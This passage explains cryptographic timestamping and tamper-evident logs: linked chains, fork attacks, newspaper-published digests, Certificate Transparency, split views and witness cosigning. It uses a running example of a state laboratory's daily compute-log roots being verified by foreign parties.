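### Linking each stamp to the one before

Haber and Stornetta's remedy for a dishonest service was to spread evidence of each stamp among its other clients. Suppose the operator's root for day 12 is the service's request number 5,000. The certificate that comes back contains the number 5,000, the time, the operator's client number, the root and some linking data. In their notation,

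C<sub>n</sub> = (n, t<sub>n</sub>, ID<sub>n</sub>, y<sub>n</sub>; L<sub>n</sub>)

L<sub>n</sub> = (t<sub>n−1</sub>, ID<sub>n−1</sub>, y<sub>n−1</sub>, H(L<sub>n−1</sub>))

where *t* is the time, *ID* the client number, *y* the digest that the client sent and H a hash function. The linking data thus repeats the time, client and digest of request 4,999, together with a digest of that request's own linking data. That digest depends in turn on request 4,998, and so on back to the start. The service signs the certificate. After processing the next request, it tells the operator who made it.

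If somebody later doubts the operator's date, they can ask client 5,001 for its certificate, which should contain the operator's root. They can then check as many other clients as they like, forward from 5,002 or back from 4,999.

The service can't date a record forward, because the certificate would have to include digests from requests that it hasn't received yet. It also can't insert a record among old certificates, because the record's digest would have to appear in the certificates that followed, which other clients already hold. Inserting the record without changing those certificates would require a collision in H. Haber and Stornetta note that the chain constrains time even without the signatures, so a stolen key alone isn't enough to insert a record.

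The chain shows only that a record was stamped between the records on either side of it. With a request every minute, that is precise enough for any purpose here, but with one client a week it is of little use. The operator cannot prove a date by linking its own daily roots to each other, because it could recompute all ninety in a moment, so the other links have to belong to other people.

Clients may lose their certificates, and in the basic scheme a single loss breaks the chain. To guard against this, each certificate in a variant of the scheme includes linking data from the previous *k* requests, and the client later learns who made the next *k*. A challenger can then ask any one of those next *k* clients for their certificate.

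Haber and Stornetta wrote that the only remaining way to cheat was to prepare a false chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger that one anticipates". Computing such a chain would be easy. A service with 10,000 requests a day would have issued about 11 million certificates in three years, and one computer could hash that many within a minute. Getting the clients to cooperate would be harder, because each one that the challenger contacts has to produce a certificate from the false chain. A private company would have to bribe a great many strangers, but a state whose time-stamping service has only domestic clients can tell them what to answer.

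*Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (Just, 1998) showed that a service needs only one colluding client to backdate a record by forking the chain. In the example, a year after day 12, the operator and the service make a certificate for a false root. They link it to request 4,999, date it to day 12 and number it 5,000. The service then links new, honest requests to it. A challenger who moves forward from the false certificate finds genuine clients. A challenger who moves back reaches client 4,999, who names the operator as the next client, because the operator did make the next request that day.

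The attack requires the dishonest client to have stamped something, even a meaningless file, at the point where it later wants to insert a record. An operator that commits every day for ninety days has created ninety such points. Linking each certificate to *k* neighbours doesn't prevent the fork either, because the client can stamp *k* files in a row. Just concedes that this gets harder as *k* grows.

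In the forged branch, the certificate after the false one carries today's date, leaving a visible gap of a year. The scheme sets no maximum gap, so Just doubted that a challenger would know what to make of this one. A verifier who knows about the attack could set a maximum. A verifier could also check whether a path of links leads from one certificate to another. No path leads from the false certificate for day 12 to a genuine one from day 13, because they are on different branches.

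The more thorough remedy is to publish the chain's values widely as they are produced, which Just considered a necessary part of the scheme. Haber and Stornetta write in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the security of a later system depends partly on "the reliable availability of certain hash values". Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used their ideas since 1995, printing its current hash value in the *New York Times*, and that Bitcoin's founding paper cites their work.

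### Letting the digest choose the signers

Haber and Stornetta's other scheme needs no central service. The client feeds the digest into a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short input into a long and unpredictable output, and reads the output as a list of *k* client numbers from a public directory. The client sends the digest to each person on the list, who replies with a signed message that gives the digest and the time. The *k* signatures together are the timestamp. Anyone can later repeat the calculation to check that these were the right signers.

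The client can't choose friendly signers, because the digest determines the list. To get a false date, it needs a digest that happens to select only people who will lie. If a share *e* of the directory is corruptible, a random list of *k* signers consists entirely of such people with probability *e*<sup>k</sup>, so a forger needs *e*<sup>−k</sup> attempts on average. The number of signatures needed for a given level of protection is therefore

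*k* = log(attempts) / log(1/*e*)

| Corruptible share of signers | *k* for 2<sup>80</sup> attempts | *k* for 2<sup>128</sup> attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 39 |
| 50% | 80 | 128 |
| 90% | 527 | 843 |
| 99% | 5,518 | 8,828 |

Haber and Stornetta mention 90% as a highly pessimistic case that still doesn't make *k* prohibitively large. But 2<sup>80</sup> attempts, about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, are now within a state's reach. Cankaya and colleagues give a rate of 5.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> digests a month for a Bitcoin-mining chip, so about 2,300 chips could compute 2<sup>80</sup> digests in a month. Those chips can't run this particular search, but a state could have similar ones built, so the right-hand column is the safer choice.

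The forger also has to find a plausible document with a suitable digest. This is not an obstacle if each entry contains a secret random value, as it should for secrecy, because the forger can keep the same false text and change the random value until the digest is suitable.

Some signers will be offline when a request arrives. Haber and Stornetta suggest accepting a timestamp if some smaller number of the *k* have signed, which would then require a larger *k*. Suppose half the signers are corruptible and a verifier accepts 70 signatures out of 80. The forger then needs a list with at least 70 corruptible names, and can say that the others didn't answer. Finding one takes about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> attempts on average, which an ordinary computer could make in a few days. Requiring 147 signatures out of 168 brings the average back to about 2<sup>80</sup> attempts. In a war, cut cables could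 make almost any absence believable, so the two sides would need to settle these numbers beforehand.

If every signer lives on the state's territory, *e* is 1 and no value of *k* helps. A state with a small share can also increase it by registering new clients. Adding 99 for every honest client puts the directory in the bottom row of the table, where each daily root needs thousands of signatures. Someone outside the state must therefore decide who may join.

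The relevant share is also the share at the time of the forgery, which may be years after the claimed date. By then, the state may have stolen more keys or become allied with more of the signers' governments.

An operator at war would find it harder to collect signatures from random signers than to use a linking service, because it must reach perhaps a hundred or more signers in other countries every evening instead of making one connection. But once the signatures arrive, the operator has everything it needs for a later check. A linked certificate is useful only if other clients have kept theirs and are still willing to show them after the war.

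### Proving which of two stamps came first

A linked chain is also slow to check. To show that request 5,000 came before request 900,000, someone has to follow every link between them, so a single check can cost as much work as building the chain. Buldas and colleagues solved this by giving each stamp one additional link that reaches further back. They define the value for stamp *n* as

L<sub>n</sub> = H(H<sub>n</sub>, L<sub>n−1</sub>, L<sub>f(n)</sub>)

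where H<sub>n</sub> is a digest of the document and its number, L<sub>n−1</sub> is the value of the previous stamp, and L<sub>f(n)</sub> is the value of an earlier one. To choose *f*(*n*), they arrange the stamps in blocks of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each made of two smaller blocks and one further stamp. Every stamp completes a block, and its additional link skips that block and goes to the stamp just before it. Stamps 8, 9 and 10, for example, form a block of three, so stamp 10 links directly to stamp 7. To prove that stamp 4 came before stamp 10, one follows the links from 10 to 7, 6, 5 and 4, which takes four steps instead of six.

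The saving grows quickly with the length of the chain. Buldas and colleagues prove that, for any *k* above 2, no two stamps in a chain of fewer than 2<sup>k</sup> are more than 3*k* − 5 steps apart. A service with 10,000 requests a day issues 900,000 stamps during the 90-day run, which is fewer than 2<sup>20</sup>, so any two of them are at most 55 steps apart. Each client's stamp, with the data needed for such proofs, is less than four kilobytes.

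Clients can audit the service by occasionally requesting stamps and checking that they link correctly. If someone accuses the service of issuing a false stamp, it can produce all the stamps from that period and show that they lead to the value it published. The additional links don't make it harder for a state to build a false chain, but the short proof reduces the work of comparing a stamp with one that an outsider already holds.

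A path from stamp *n* to stamp *m* shows that document *n* existed when the service computed the value for *m*. It doesn't show that document *m* was new, or when this happened. Buldas and colleagues therefore propose that verifiers have a random number stamped and note the time themselves. In the example, a rival government could send the service in the operator's country a fresh random number every day at noon. If the links place the operator's root between the numbers for day 12 and day 13, the rival knows from its own clock when the service stamped the root, even if it trusts neither the service nor its signature. This also defeats Just's fork, because a root added a year later can't lead to the number the rival sent on day 13.

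But a third country would have to trust the rival about when it sent each number. Buldas and colleagues also require the service to publish its values regularly in the mass media, where people on neither side can keep them.

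## Publishing the digest in newspapers

A newspaper suits this purpose because thousands of strangers receive the same text on the same day, and some of them keep it. But nobody would pay to print a notice for every document. Bayer and colleagues proposed a method for handling large numbers of banal transactions that "history just isn't interested" in. It combines all the requests of a period into one Merkle tree and advertises only the root in a newspaper, which libraries later keep on microfilm. Local groups could build the lower parts of the tree and regional groups the upper ones, so the system doesn't need a central company.

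Surety, a company that Bellcore scientists founded in 1994, began selling such a service the following year. According to ESJ's *Protecting Data with a Digital Notary* (1999), the client's software made a fingerprint of each file with two hash functions, so a forger would have needed two files that collided under both. Surety returned a timestamp, combined the fingerprint with about 600,000 others from the same week, and printed one value for them all in the *New York Times*. If the company had strung the fingerprints together and hashed them, a checker would have needed all 600,000, or about 22 megabytes. Surety's *Our Technology* describes grouping simultaneous requests in Merkle trees and linking each root to the value before it. In a tree of 600,000 entries, a checker needs only 20 digests. The linking also makes each weekly value depend on every fingerprint the company has processed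 up to then.

It is less certain that the notice still appears. Surety's website describes it in the present tense, but the independent reports date from 1999 (ESJ) and 2007 (Route Fifty's *Proof positive*). Websites often still describe practices that have ended, so anyone who plans to rely on the service should first buy a few recent issues and look for the value.

### Checking a record against the printed value

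Suppose the operator in the running example sent its root for day 12 to a weekly service of this kind. Years later, a verifier wants to check the checkpoint saved at 14:00 that day.

1. The verifier hashes the checkpoint together with its secret random value, then follows the six digests of its path up to the day's root.
2. It follows the service's path from the day's root to the weekly value.
3. It orders that week's issue from several libraries in different countries, as paper, microfilm or page scans, and confirms that every copy has the same date and the same string of characters.
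4. It compares the string with the value it computed. A SHA-256 digest in hexadecimal has 64 characters, so this takes a minute.

Checking a record against the newspaper doesn't involve the service. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* lists the Library of Congress among the archives that hold the newspaper. The usual check is quicker but weaker. According to Route Fifty, the client's program recomputes the fingerprint and then has Surety compare the stamp with the company's own records. The law blog Letters Blogatory explains that a hacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace the digest beside it, but can't easily alter a mass-printed page. However, the printed digest only protects people who go to a library to check it.

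The printed value shows the latest date by which a record must have existed, to within the interval between issues. The issue that closes the second week covers the root for day 12, so it proves that the root existed by about day 14. For any finer time on the stamp, readers have to trust the service. Until the week's value goes to press, a dishonest service can add a record on Saturday, date it to Monday and recompute the chain. Surety's claim that nobody, itself included, can backdate a stamp therefore holds only for dates before the last printed value. Bayer and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants finer times can record the service's values as it broadcasts them.

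### Values prepared in advance

All of this assumes that nobody can attach a new record to a digest already in print. Cryptographers had long believed that the hash function's collision resistance guaranteed this, but Buldas and Saarepera showed in *On Provably Secure Time-Stamping Schemes* (2004) that nobody had proved it.

They imagine a thief, Bob, colluding with the timestamping service. Bob computes a value by any method he likes, and the service publishes it as if it were the root of a week's honest requests. Later, Alice invents something and has her description stamped. Once the invention is public, Bob replaces her name with his own and looks for a list of digests that leads from the altered description to his old value. If he finds one, his claim has an earlier date than hers.

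Collision resistance doesn't rule this out, because Bob needs only one path and a single path contains no collision. Suppose his printed value is the root of a tree whose bottom row holds every possible digest. With three-bit digests there are eight, from 000 to 111. Whatever Alice writes, the digest of Bob's version is already in the row, so he always has a valid path. With 256-bit digests the row would have 2<sup>256</sup> entries, and nobody could compute it. But a particular hash function might have a shortcut that gives the same result. Buldas and Saarepera construct a hypothetical hash function with such a shortcut that still resists collisions. So the usual methods of proof, which treat the hash function and the attacker as black boxes, can't derive the safety of printed values from collision resistance alone.

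The repair is to have the verifier accept only paths of certain shapes, where a path's shape is its number of steps and the order of its left and right turns. The service must announce a short list of permitted shapes before it starts. The simplest rule is a fixed length for every path.

Suppose Bob could often succeed, and he tries with two different documents that he couldn't have predicted. Since there are few printed values and few permitted shapes, there is a reasonable chance that both paths reach the same value by the same turns. The paths start differently and end at the same value, so at some step two different inputs must have produced the same digest, which is a collision. If nobody can find collisions, Bob can't often succeed. If the number of shapes were unlimited, the two paths could come up through different branches of one tree, and no collision would be needed.

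The limit on path length also stops a simpler trick that needs no flaw in the hash function. Suppose a state writes a false compute log with 40 details, each in two versions. That gives 2<sup>40</sup> possible logs, about 1.1 trillion, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within days. One root would cover them all, and the state could later reveal whichever log agreed with what the verifier had learned. The path to that log would have 40 steps, but in the running example, where the day's tree has 64 places, a verifier rejects any path from an entry to the day's root that doesn't have exactly six. The service's own tree needs a similar limit, or the state could hide its versions there.

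Buldas and Saarepera estimate that their proof gives practical assurance only for digests longer than 400 bits, which includes SHA-512 but not SHA-256. For 160-bit digests, they consider an attack that takes about six seconds on a computer making 10,000 hashes a second and succeeds once in 65,000 tries. Any practical service would consider that serious. Turning the attack into a search for collisions would take about 2<sup>81</sup> steps, roughly as many as brute force, so the attack could exist without contradicting anything known about the hash function.

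*Bounded Pre-Image Awareness and the Security of Hash-Tree Keyless Signatures* (Buldas, Laanoja and colleagues, 2014) later gave a tighter proof that doesn't limit the size of the tree, but it needs a stronger assumption about the hash function's inner workings. Buldas and Laur (2006) found that timestamps can be secure even if the function clients use to shorten their documents doesn't resist collisions. This is consistent with the earlier warning about clients who prepare two files with the same digest. Such a client can still swap one file for the other, but neither is backdated because both were made before the stamp.

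There is no known attack of this kind on a working service. Buldas and Saarepera note that a completely random hash function would be safe, and cryptographers often assume that the standard functions behave like random ones. But fixing the path length takes almost no extra work, and a verifier facing a state should insist on it.

### A calendar with one leaf per second

Buldas and Saarepera also invented the hash calendar, a Merkle tree with one leaf for every second since the start of 1970. A leaf's position gives its time. In a tree with eight leaves, numbered 0 to 7, the path from the root to leaf 5 goes right, left, right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for left gives 101, which is 5 in binary. The real tree is rarely so regular, but its shape depends only on the number of leaves, so anyone who knows when the service computed the root can work out which second a path belongs to.

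In October 2026 the tree has about 1.79 billion leaves, and no path needs more than 31 digests, or about a kilobyte. A forger can't just write a different time on the stamp, because each second has a different path. The calendar also exposes a service that runs its clock fast or slow, because the tree must gain exactly 2,592,000 leaves between two roots computed 30 days apart.

Guardtime, a company in Tallinn, runs such a calendar under the name KSI (Keyless Signature Infrastructure). Its *KSI Service Disclosure Statement* (2025) describes the procedure. Every second, the service combines the latest requests into a tree and adds the tree's root to the calendar as a leaf. A new stamp carries a digital signature as temporary proof. Once a month Guardtime publishes the calendar's root in a newspaper, and the client can then "extend" the stamp by replacing the signature with a path to the printed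 value. The extended stamp doesn't depend on any secret key, so a break-in like the one at DigiNotar couldn't discredit it.

To extend a stamp, the client must reach one of Guardtime's servers, but it needn't trust the server because it can check the answer against the newspaper. An operator that expects to lose its connection should therefore leave copies of its stamps with someone abroad who can extend them. Guardtime says its times are accurate to within one second, but the newspaper alone can confirm them only to within a month. The company distributes new parts of the calendar almost immediately, so a foreign government that saves them as they arrive can check the times much more precisely.

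The 2025 statement doesn't name the newspaper. Guardtime's *KSI Service Practice Statement* (2023) requires publication in at least two independent periodicals, and the *Financial Times* has carried the value in the past. The Estonian state has been the best-known user. In a Guardtime post, Siim Sikkut, then the government's chief information officer, dates its use to 2012, and the company lists health, justice and business data among the records covered. Since 12 June 2025 the service has no longer been qualified under EU law, so new stamps lack the legal presumption that their date is accurate, but this doesn't affect the evidence in the newspaper.

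Guardtime's default check uses a signed file of published values that the company distributes online, not the newspaper itself. Another setting accepts a value the user supplies, such as one typed in from the printed page. A verifier should choose that setting if the state in question could pressure Guardtime or the companies that certify its file.

### Reprinting the past

A state that controls its press can print a new version of an old issue with a different digest in it, put that version in its libraries, remake the microfilm and edit the online archive. But it would also have to replace every other copy, including those in foreign libraries and private hands. Readers have long had to tell real old newspapers from imitations, and the Library of Congress's *Information Circulars (on Authenticating Old Newspapers)* cover particular issues, such as the *New York Herald* of 15 April 1865,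 the day Lincoln died.

How well the method resists a state therefore depends on where the newspaper's readers live. *A History of the Financial Times*, a page by the old-newspaper seller Historic Newspapers, reports 23 printing sites for the paper and, by 1998, more sales abroad than in Britain. Even the British government couldn't recall the copies sold abroad. A regional daily that nobody abroad reads offers almost no protection, and two titles controlled by the same ministry are no better than one. A state could also print one digest at home and another abroad, so the verifier should order copies from both places.

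During a war, the operator may have trouble publishing in a foreign newspaper. Guardtime checks customers outside the EU against EU and UN sanctions lists, so a laboratory could lose access when it most needs foreign evidence. A neutral organisation could submit the daily root for the laboratory, or buy a notice in its own name.

### Misprints, closures and cut cables

A single wrong character in the printed value makes the final comparison fail. Guardtime checks the files before they go to the printer, then checks a copy of the newspaper. If the printed value is wrong, it withholds the electronic version and prints the value again as soon as it can. If a state claims that an inconvenient value was a misprint, the claim is easy to test. Two unrelated hexadecimal digests agree in about 4 of their 64 places by chance, so a string that matches in 63 places is almost certainly a typing error,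 and one that matches in 5 is a different value. The second newspaper should also have the correct version. A missing issue makes the no-later-than bound only one issue later, because each later value in Surety's chain or Guardtime's calendar also covers the earlier records.

If a newspaper closes, libraries still hold its old issues, and the service can publish in another newspaper. It is more serious if the service itself closes. Guardtime promises to tell its customers at least four months ahead, stop issuing stamps two months before the end, and publish at least one more value after the last stamp. A client that hasn't extended its stamps before the servers close can't link them to the printed value unless someone has saved the calendar. Guardtime promises to keep its checking software online for only a month after the last stamp, so the operator should store the software and the extended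 stamps with its records.

A newspaper that gives up its print edition loses most of its value as evidence. A web page has one master copy, which the publisher can edit by choice or under a government order, and databases that store only the text of articles may leave out paid notices. The verifier would then need a copy of the page that someone saved at the time. Jämthagen and Hell (2017), in *Blockchain-based publishing layer for the Keyless Signing Infrastructure*, also see several limitations in the existing ways of publishing the monthly root and propose using a blockchain.

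Print has an advantage when networks fail. *January in cyberspace* (2026), a monthly summary by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), describes how digital signing broke down at midnight on 1 January and ambulance crews went back to pen and paper. A verifier who already has the records, the software and the newspaper can do the whole check offline. Someone can also easily send a digest to the newspaper without the internet, by reading its 64 characters over a telephone or radio.

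If even those links are down, the operator can place the notice in a local paper, and staff from neutral embassies can buy the paper at a kiosk that morning. The state can't replace the copies they keep, and they can testify to the date. Without a neutral party to collect it, a notice in a domestic newspaper proves nothing to a rival.

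## Entering the digest in a public log checked by witnesses

A newspaper dates a digest to within a day at best, and checking it means finding an old copy. A public log is quicker to use. It is a list that an operator publishes online and may only add to, built as a Merkle tree so that outsiders can check for removals and changes. The largest public logs hold website certificates, and engineers have spent more than a decade working out how their operators could cheat.

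### Certificate Transparency

The false Google certificate from DigiNotar stayed in use for weeks, partly because nobody outside the company could see what its servers had signed. Any of several hundred certificate authorities can issue a certificate for any website, and the site's owner may never hear of it. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) describes a remedy in which authorities enter their certificates in public logs that anyone can search for false ones. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the site's owner can find it and object. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the authority Symantec, whose false certificates turned up in the logs, and reports that all major browsers now support the system.

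An authority sends a draft of each certificate to a log's operator, who immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. The timestamp gives the time of submission and the log's identity, and commits the operator to adding the certificate to the log within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. According to the Certificate Transparency website, the delay gives operators time to fix faults. The authority copies the timestamps into the finished certificate, and browsers require at least two from different logs. Anyone who holds a timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Laurie writes that an operator's failure to supply this proof is evidence against the log.

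The log's operator takes the time from its own clock, so its timestamp proves no more than a time-stamping authority's token does. The dates that certificate authorities write into certificates are no stronger as proof. In 2016, for example, the Chinese certificate authority WoSign backdated some of the certificates it issued.

An entry's position in the log is better evidence of its date than the operator's clock. Suppose a foreign archive receives a signed tree head (the operator's signed statement of the log's size and root) on 1 June, when the log has a million entries. All of those entries existed by that day, because the head covers them. If the operator later adds a record and dates it to May, the record will come after those million entries, which contradicts its date. The archive doesn't have to trust the operator's clock, but it does have to check that the current log still begins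 with the same million entries.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

To see how the check works, suppose a log has four entries with digests *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator hashes *a* with *b* to get *g*, *c* with *d* to get *h*, and *g* with *h* to get the root R<sub>4</sub>. A reader keeps the signed head, which contains the size 4 and R<sub>4</sub>.

The operator then adds three entries with digests *e*, *f* and *j*. It hashes *e* with *f* to get *i*, and *i* with *j* to get *l*. The new root is

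R<sub>7</sub> = H(R<sub>4</sub>, *l*)

To prove that the third entry is in the new tree, the operator supplies *d*, *g* and *l*. The reader hashes *c* with *d*, hashes the result with *g* on the left, then hashes that with *l* on the right and compares the final result with R<sub>7</sub>. This is the same kind of inclusion path as in the daily tree, but for a log that keeps growing.

A consistency proof shows that the tree of seven begins with the same four entries as the tree of four. Here the proof is a single digest, *l*. The reader hashes the old root, R<sub>4</sub>, with *l* and checks that the result is R<sub>7</sub>. If the operator had replaced the third entry, the left half of the new tree would have a different root, and the operator would need a hash collision to pass the check.

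An old tree with four entries is convenient because it remains intact as the left half of the new one. A reader who kept the head for three entries needs four digests, *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*, to check that the new tree extends the old one. Hashing *g* with *c* gives the old root, and combining all four gives the new root.

Certificate logs accept only certificates, so the operator in the running example can't submit its daily root to one directly. It could order a certificate for a web address that spells out the root, with the root split in two because no part of an address may exceed 63 characters. These logs are also temporary. IPng Networks, for example, archives each log in its *Certificate Transparency* project after the log's certificates have expired and later takes its address offline, so the operator would have to save its proofs at once.

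Sigsum, an open-source design for logs that store only signed digests, is a better fit. In its first version, the submitter proves that it controls an internet domain, which limits spam, and sends 32 bytes with a signature. The log's operator doesn't promise in advance to add the entry, so the submitter waits, typically five to ten minutes, until the entry is in the tree and it can collect a proof. The submitter gives verifiers the proof along with the record, and they can check it without contacting the log, even if the log has closed.

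### Split views

A consistency proof compares two heads that the same reader has seen, so it can't show what the operator has given to other readers. Suppose the state that runs the laboratory also runs the log. After the fourth entry, the operator continues with two trees. The fifth entry is the root of a true compute log with 16,000 chips in one tree, and the root of a false compute log with 9,000 in the other. Readers in one country receive the first tree and readers in another receive the second, and each group finds that its new head correctly extends R<sub>4</sub>. Giving different readers different trees in this way is called a split view. If both roots were in one tree, any reader could see that the facility had committed twice for the same day.

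The operator can also fork the log later. For example, a year on, it could return to the fourth entry, build a new branch containing a forged record and show that branch to somebody who never kept a log head. Just's dishonest service did much the same with its chain of certificates.

An operator that splits its log risks being caught, because it signs every tree head. Under *tlog checkpoint*, a current format for these heads, an operator must never sign two heads that no consistency proof can connect. Two signed heads with the same size but different roots prove misconduct to anyone who sees both.

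Readers can find such a pair by comparing what the log has shown them, which engineers call gossip. This has proved awkward on the web because browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and a method for relaying information through websites relied on a web feature that is now obsolete. A browser that asked a log for inclusion proofs would also reveal which sites its user visits, so no browser asks for them. Chrome has an alternative called SCT auditing, in which users who opt in send a random selection of their certificates and signed timestamps to Google, which checks them against the logs.

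Treitz examined these remedies with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exists under stated assumptions. Treitz tested for accountability, which requires the evidence to identify every guilty party and no innocent one after someone accepts a false certificate. The model includes corrupt authorities, log operators and monitors (parties that search the logs for false certificates).

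| Checks in place | Who must be honest for the evidence to identify a cheating authority | Can an honest monitor catch a cheating log? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | Monitor and logs | No |
| SCT auditing | Monitor | Yes |
| SCT auditing, with signed receipts from the monitor | None of the three roles | Yes |
| Gossip about tree heads | Monitor and logs | Yes |

Gossip does worse than auditing because a tree head doesn't contain the certificates. A dishonest operator can give a reader a certificate with a valid proof, then show the monitor a tree that lacks it. The monitor learns that the operator cheated but can't tell whether the missing certificate was false or harmless. Foreign recipients of daily roots can avoid this problem by exchanging the signed entries along with the heads. Entries are tiny, and because they reveal nothing about the record, the recipients don't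 face the privacy problem that browsers do.

The proofs hold only for certificates that somebody audits. Chrome audits a random selection, so the chance of catching an attacker follows the same formula as for sampling training records. Without auditing, an attacker needs two dishonest logs out of the seven or eight that browsers accept, and can choose which two. Treitz's model also assumes that the tree proofs are correct and that all parties share one clock, so it tests whether a log can hide an entry but not whether it can give the entry a false date.

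Comparing notes also requires a channel that the log's operator doesn't control, which may be hard to find when a state controls the networks. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) presents a protocol for users who can reach one another only through the suspect server, apart from an occasional meeting or phone call.

In each period, the server sends every user a signed value, such as the root of a log. Each user signs the value she received, and the server forwards her signed copy to her contacts, who compare it with the value they received. The server can't forge her signature, so it can't alter the copy. If it doesn't forward the copy, her contacts notice and check with her directly. They either clear up the problem or find that the server signed two different values for the same period, which they can prove to anyone.

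Replacing a key is difficult when a user has lost her device, because the server could distribute a false key in her name. She first meets one contact, who gives her the current value and keys. Each of her contacts accepts her new key only after a majority of her other contacts have confirmed it. Since many contacts don't know one another, the server also gives every user the keys of their contacts' contacts.

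Kucherenko and colleagues prove that in each period either all users end up with the same value or at least one honest user has publishable proof of cheating. The result holds even if the server steals some users' keys, provided those users aren't too close together in the network of contacts. It also requires that everyone is online in every period and that the periods are synchronised. The researchers describe the protocol as a first demonstration of feasibility that isn't ready for use.

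A war would break the assumption about staying online. Kucherenko and colleagues also argue that every lost key requires at least one contact outside the server's channels, and this applies to foreign archives too. An archive that has lost its keys and can communicate only through the hostile state's network can't recover safely until it finds another way to reach someone it knows.

### Witnesses that cosign each head

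Gossip detects a split view after readers have accepted a false head. Readers can instead refuse any head that independent witnesses haven't signed. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed this for many kinds of authority, including timestamping services and logs. The authority sends each statement to its witnesses, collects their signatures and distributes them with the statement. A reader who requires F + 1 cosignatures is protected as long as no more than F witnesses are corrupt. Unlike gossip, this also protects a reader whose entire network the attacker controls, because everything needed for the check comes with the statement.

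The protocol, CoSi, was built for very large groups of witnesses. They pass messages along a tree and combine their signatures into one compact signature, which also records who was missing. On a test network with delays of 100 milliseconds, 8,000 witnesses signed in under two seconds, whereas collecting signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 512 witnesses. Adding CoSi to a certificate log's software required changing 315 lines of code. For timestamps, Syta and colleagues wanted each witness to compare the proposed time with its own clock. Someone who stole the authority's key could then backdate a stamp only by the small clock difference that witnesses tolerate, unless he also corrupted enough of them.

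Current witness systems are simpler and much smaller. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a log and a witness proceed as follows:

1. The log's operator sends the witness a new signed tree head, the size of the last head that the witness cosigned, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and compares the stated size with its own record. If they differ, it returns the size it has on record and doesn't sign.
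3. It verifies the consistency proof. If the new head has the same size as the old one, the roots must be identical.
4. It saves the new head, signs it together with the time on its own clock, and returns this cosignature.

In the small example, a witness that has cosigned the true tree of seven entries will refuse the false tree of seven, because it has already saved a different root for that size. The witness must check and save each tree in a single step. Otherwise, if it handled two requests at once, it might save the shorter tree last and later cosign a branch that left out the newest entries.

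In the *Transparency Log Cosignatures* specification, a dated cosignature means that, as of the stated time, the head was the largest consistent one the witness had seen for that log. Any record under the head therefore existed by then, provided the witness was honest and its clock was accurate. The log's own clock no longer matters, since the head contains only the log's name, size and root.

A witness that cosigns a head doesn't vouch for the log's entries, which it doesn't examine, or for any extra lines the operator adds to the head. One of the two permitted signature types leaves those lines out, so a laboratory shouldn't put its daily root in them. One witness's signature also doesn't show that other witnesses saw the same tree.

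A single cosignature also gives little evidence about the log's past. In *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a message to Sigsum's mailing list, Möller pointed out that a witness making its first cosignature has no earlier head for comparison. He described an isolated cosignature as a claim about the state of the witness, which now has the information to notice later changes. In a follow-up, he concluded that such a cosignature shows that the operator has published an item in a way that is hard to "un-publish". That is enough for a date, but a verifier who wants assurance that nobody removed earlier entries needs a series of cosignatures from the same witness, such as one for each day of the run.

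An operator can show a reader an old head with genuine signatures, so cosignatures don't guarantee that the head is the latest. Sigsum's first design limited this by having witnesses poll logs at least once a minute and refuse heads older than five minutes. The current protocol has no settled way for monitors to obtain fresh cosignatures, so a verifier who wants the latest state of a log should check the dates on the cosignatures.

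Operators can use either Ed25519 signatures, which take 64 bytes, or ML-DSA-44 signatures, which take 2,420 bytes but should withstand quantum computers. The specification recommends ML-DSA-44 for new systems, and it is the sensible choice for records that someone may check decades later. Ten ML-DSA-44 cosignatures a day, each with an eight-byte timestamp, take up about 2.2 megabytes over the 90-day run.

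### The witness network in 2026

Few witnesses are in regular service. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians around the world run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small computers whose hardware and software are open to inspection. One Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and transparency.dev acknowledges that all 15 therefore depend on a single organisation's reputation. An earlier network from the same team covered six logs or families of logs, including those for modules in the Go programming language, Android software and Linux firmware.

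Several organisations also run witnesses as network services, mostly as trials. In spring 2026 Google had development and staging (pre-release) witnesses and was still preparing its production service. IPng Networks, a Swiss company, has a testing and a staging witness but no launch date for production. It has tested the staging witness at 600 requests a second with 50,000 logs, so capacity isn't what is delaying the launch. *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes Geomys' witness, which runs on the same machine as the company's production certificate logs, keeps its keys in ordinary software and alerts nobody at night if it fails.

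Sigsum has the clearest claim to production use. Sigsum (2025) released its first built-in policy for production logs and witnesses in December 2025. A policy lists the logs and witnesses that a verifier accepts and sets the quorum, the number of cosignatures it requires. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, writes that this one has two logs and three witnesses. The witnesses belong to Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis, Swedish companies with the same parent. He calls this a weakness and expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

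The existing network could detect a careless or hacked log operator, but it isn't yet fit to settle a dispute between governments, because one company or court order could affect most of the witnesses that a verifier would rely on. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) is a draft standard for a new kind of website certificate that includes cosignatures. If browsers adopt it, more organisations may have a commercial reason to run reliable cosigning services, which could reduce this dependence.

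### How many cosignatures to require

Suppose 15 independent witnesses serve the log and a verifier requires ten cosignatures on every head. To present a split view, the operator needs ten cosignatures on each of two conflicting heads, or 20 in all. An honest witness signs only one of the two, so the operator needs at least five corrupt witnesses that sign both. It can then show one tree to five of the honest witnesses and the other tree to the remaining five. With four corrupt witnesses, it can get at most 19 cosignatures.

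A log head can be backdated only if all ten cosigning witnesses lied about the time or lost control of their keys, because honest witnesses sign with the current time. This holds only if the verifier takes the latest of the ten times as the no-later-than bound. If it took the earliest, a single corrupt witness could fool it.

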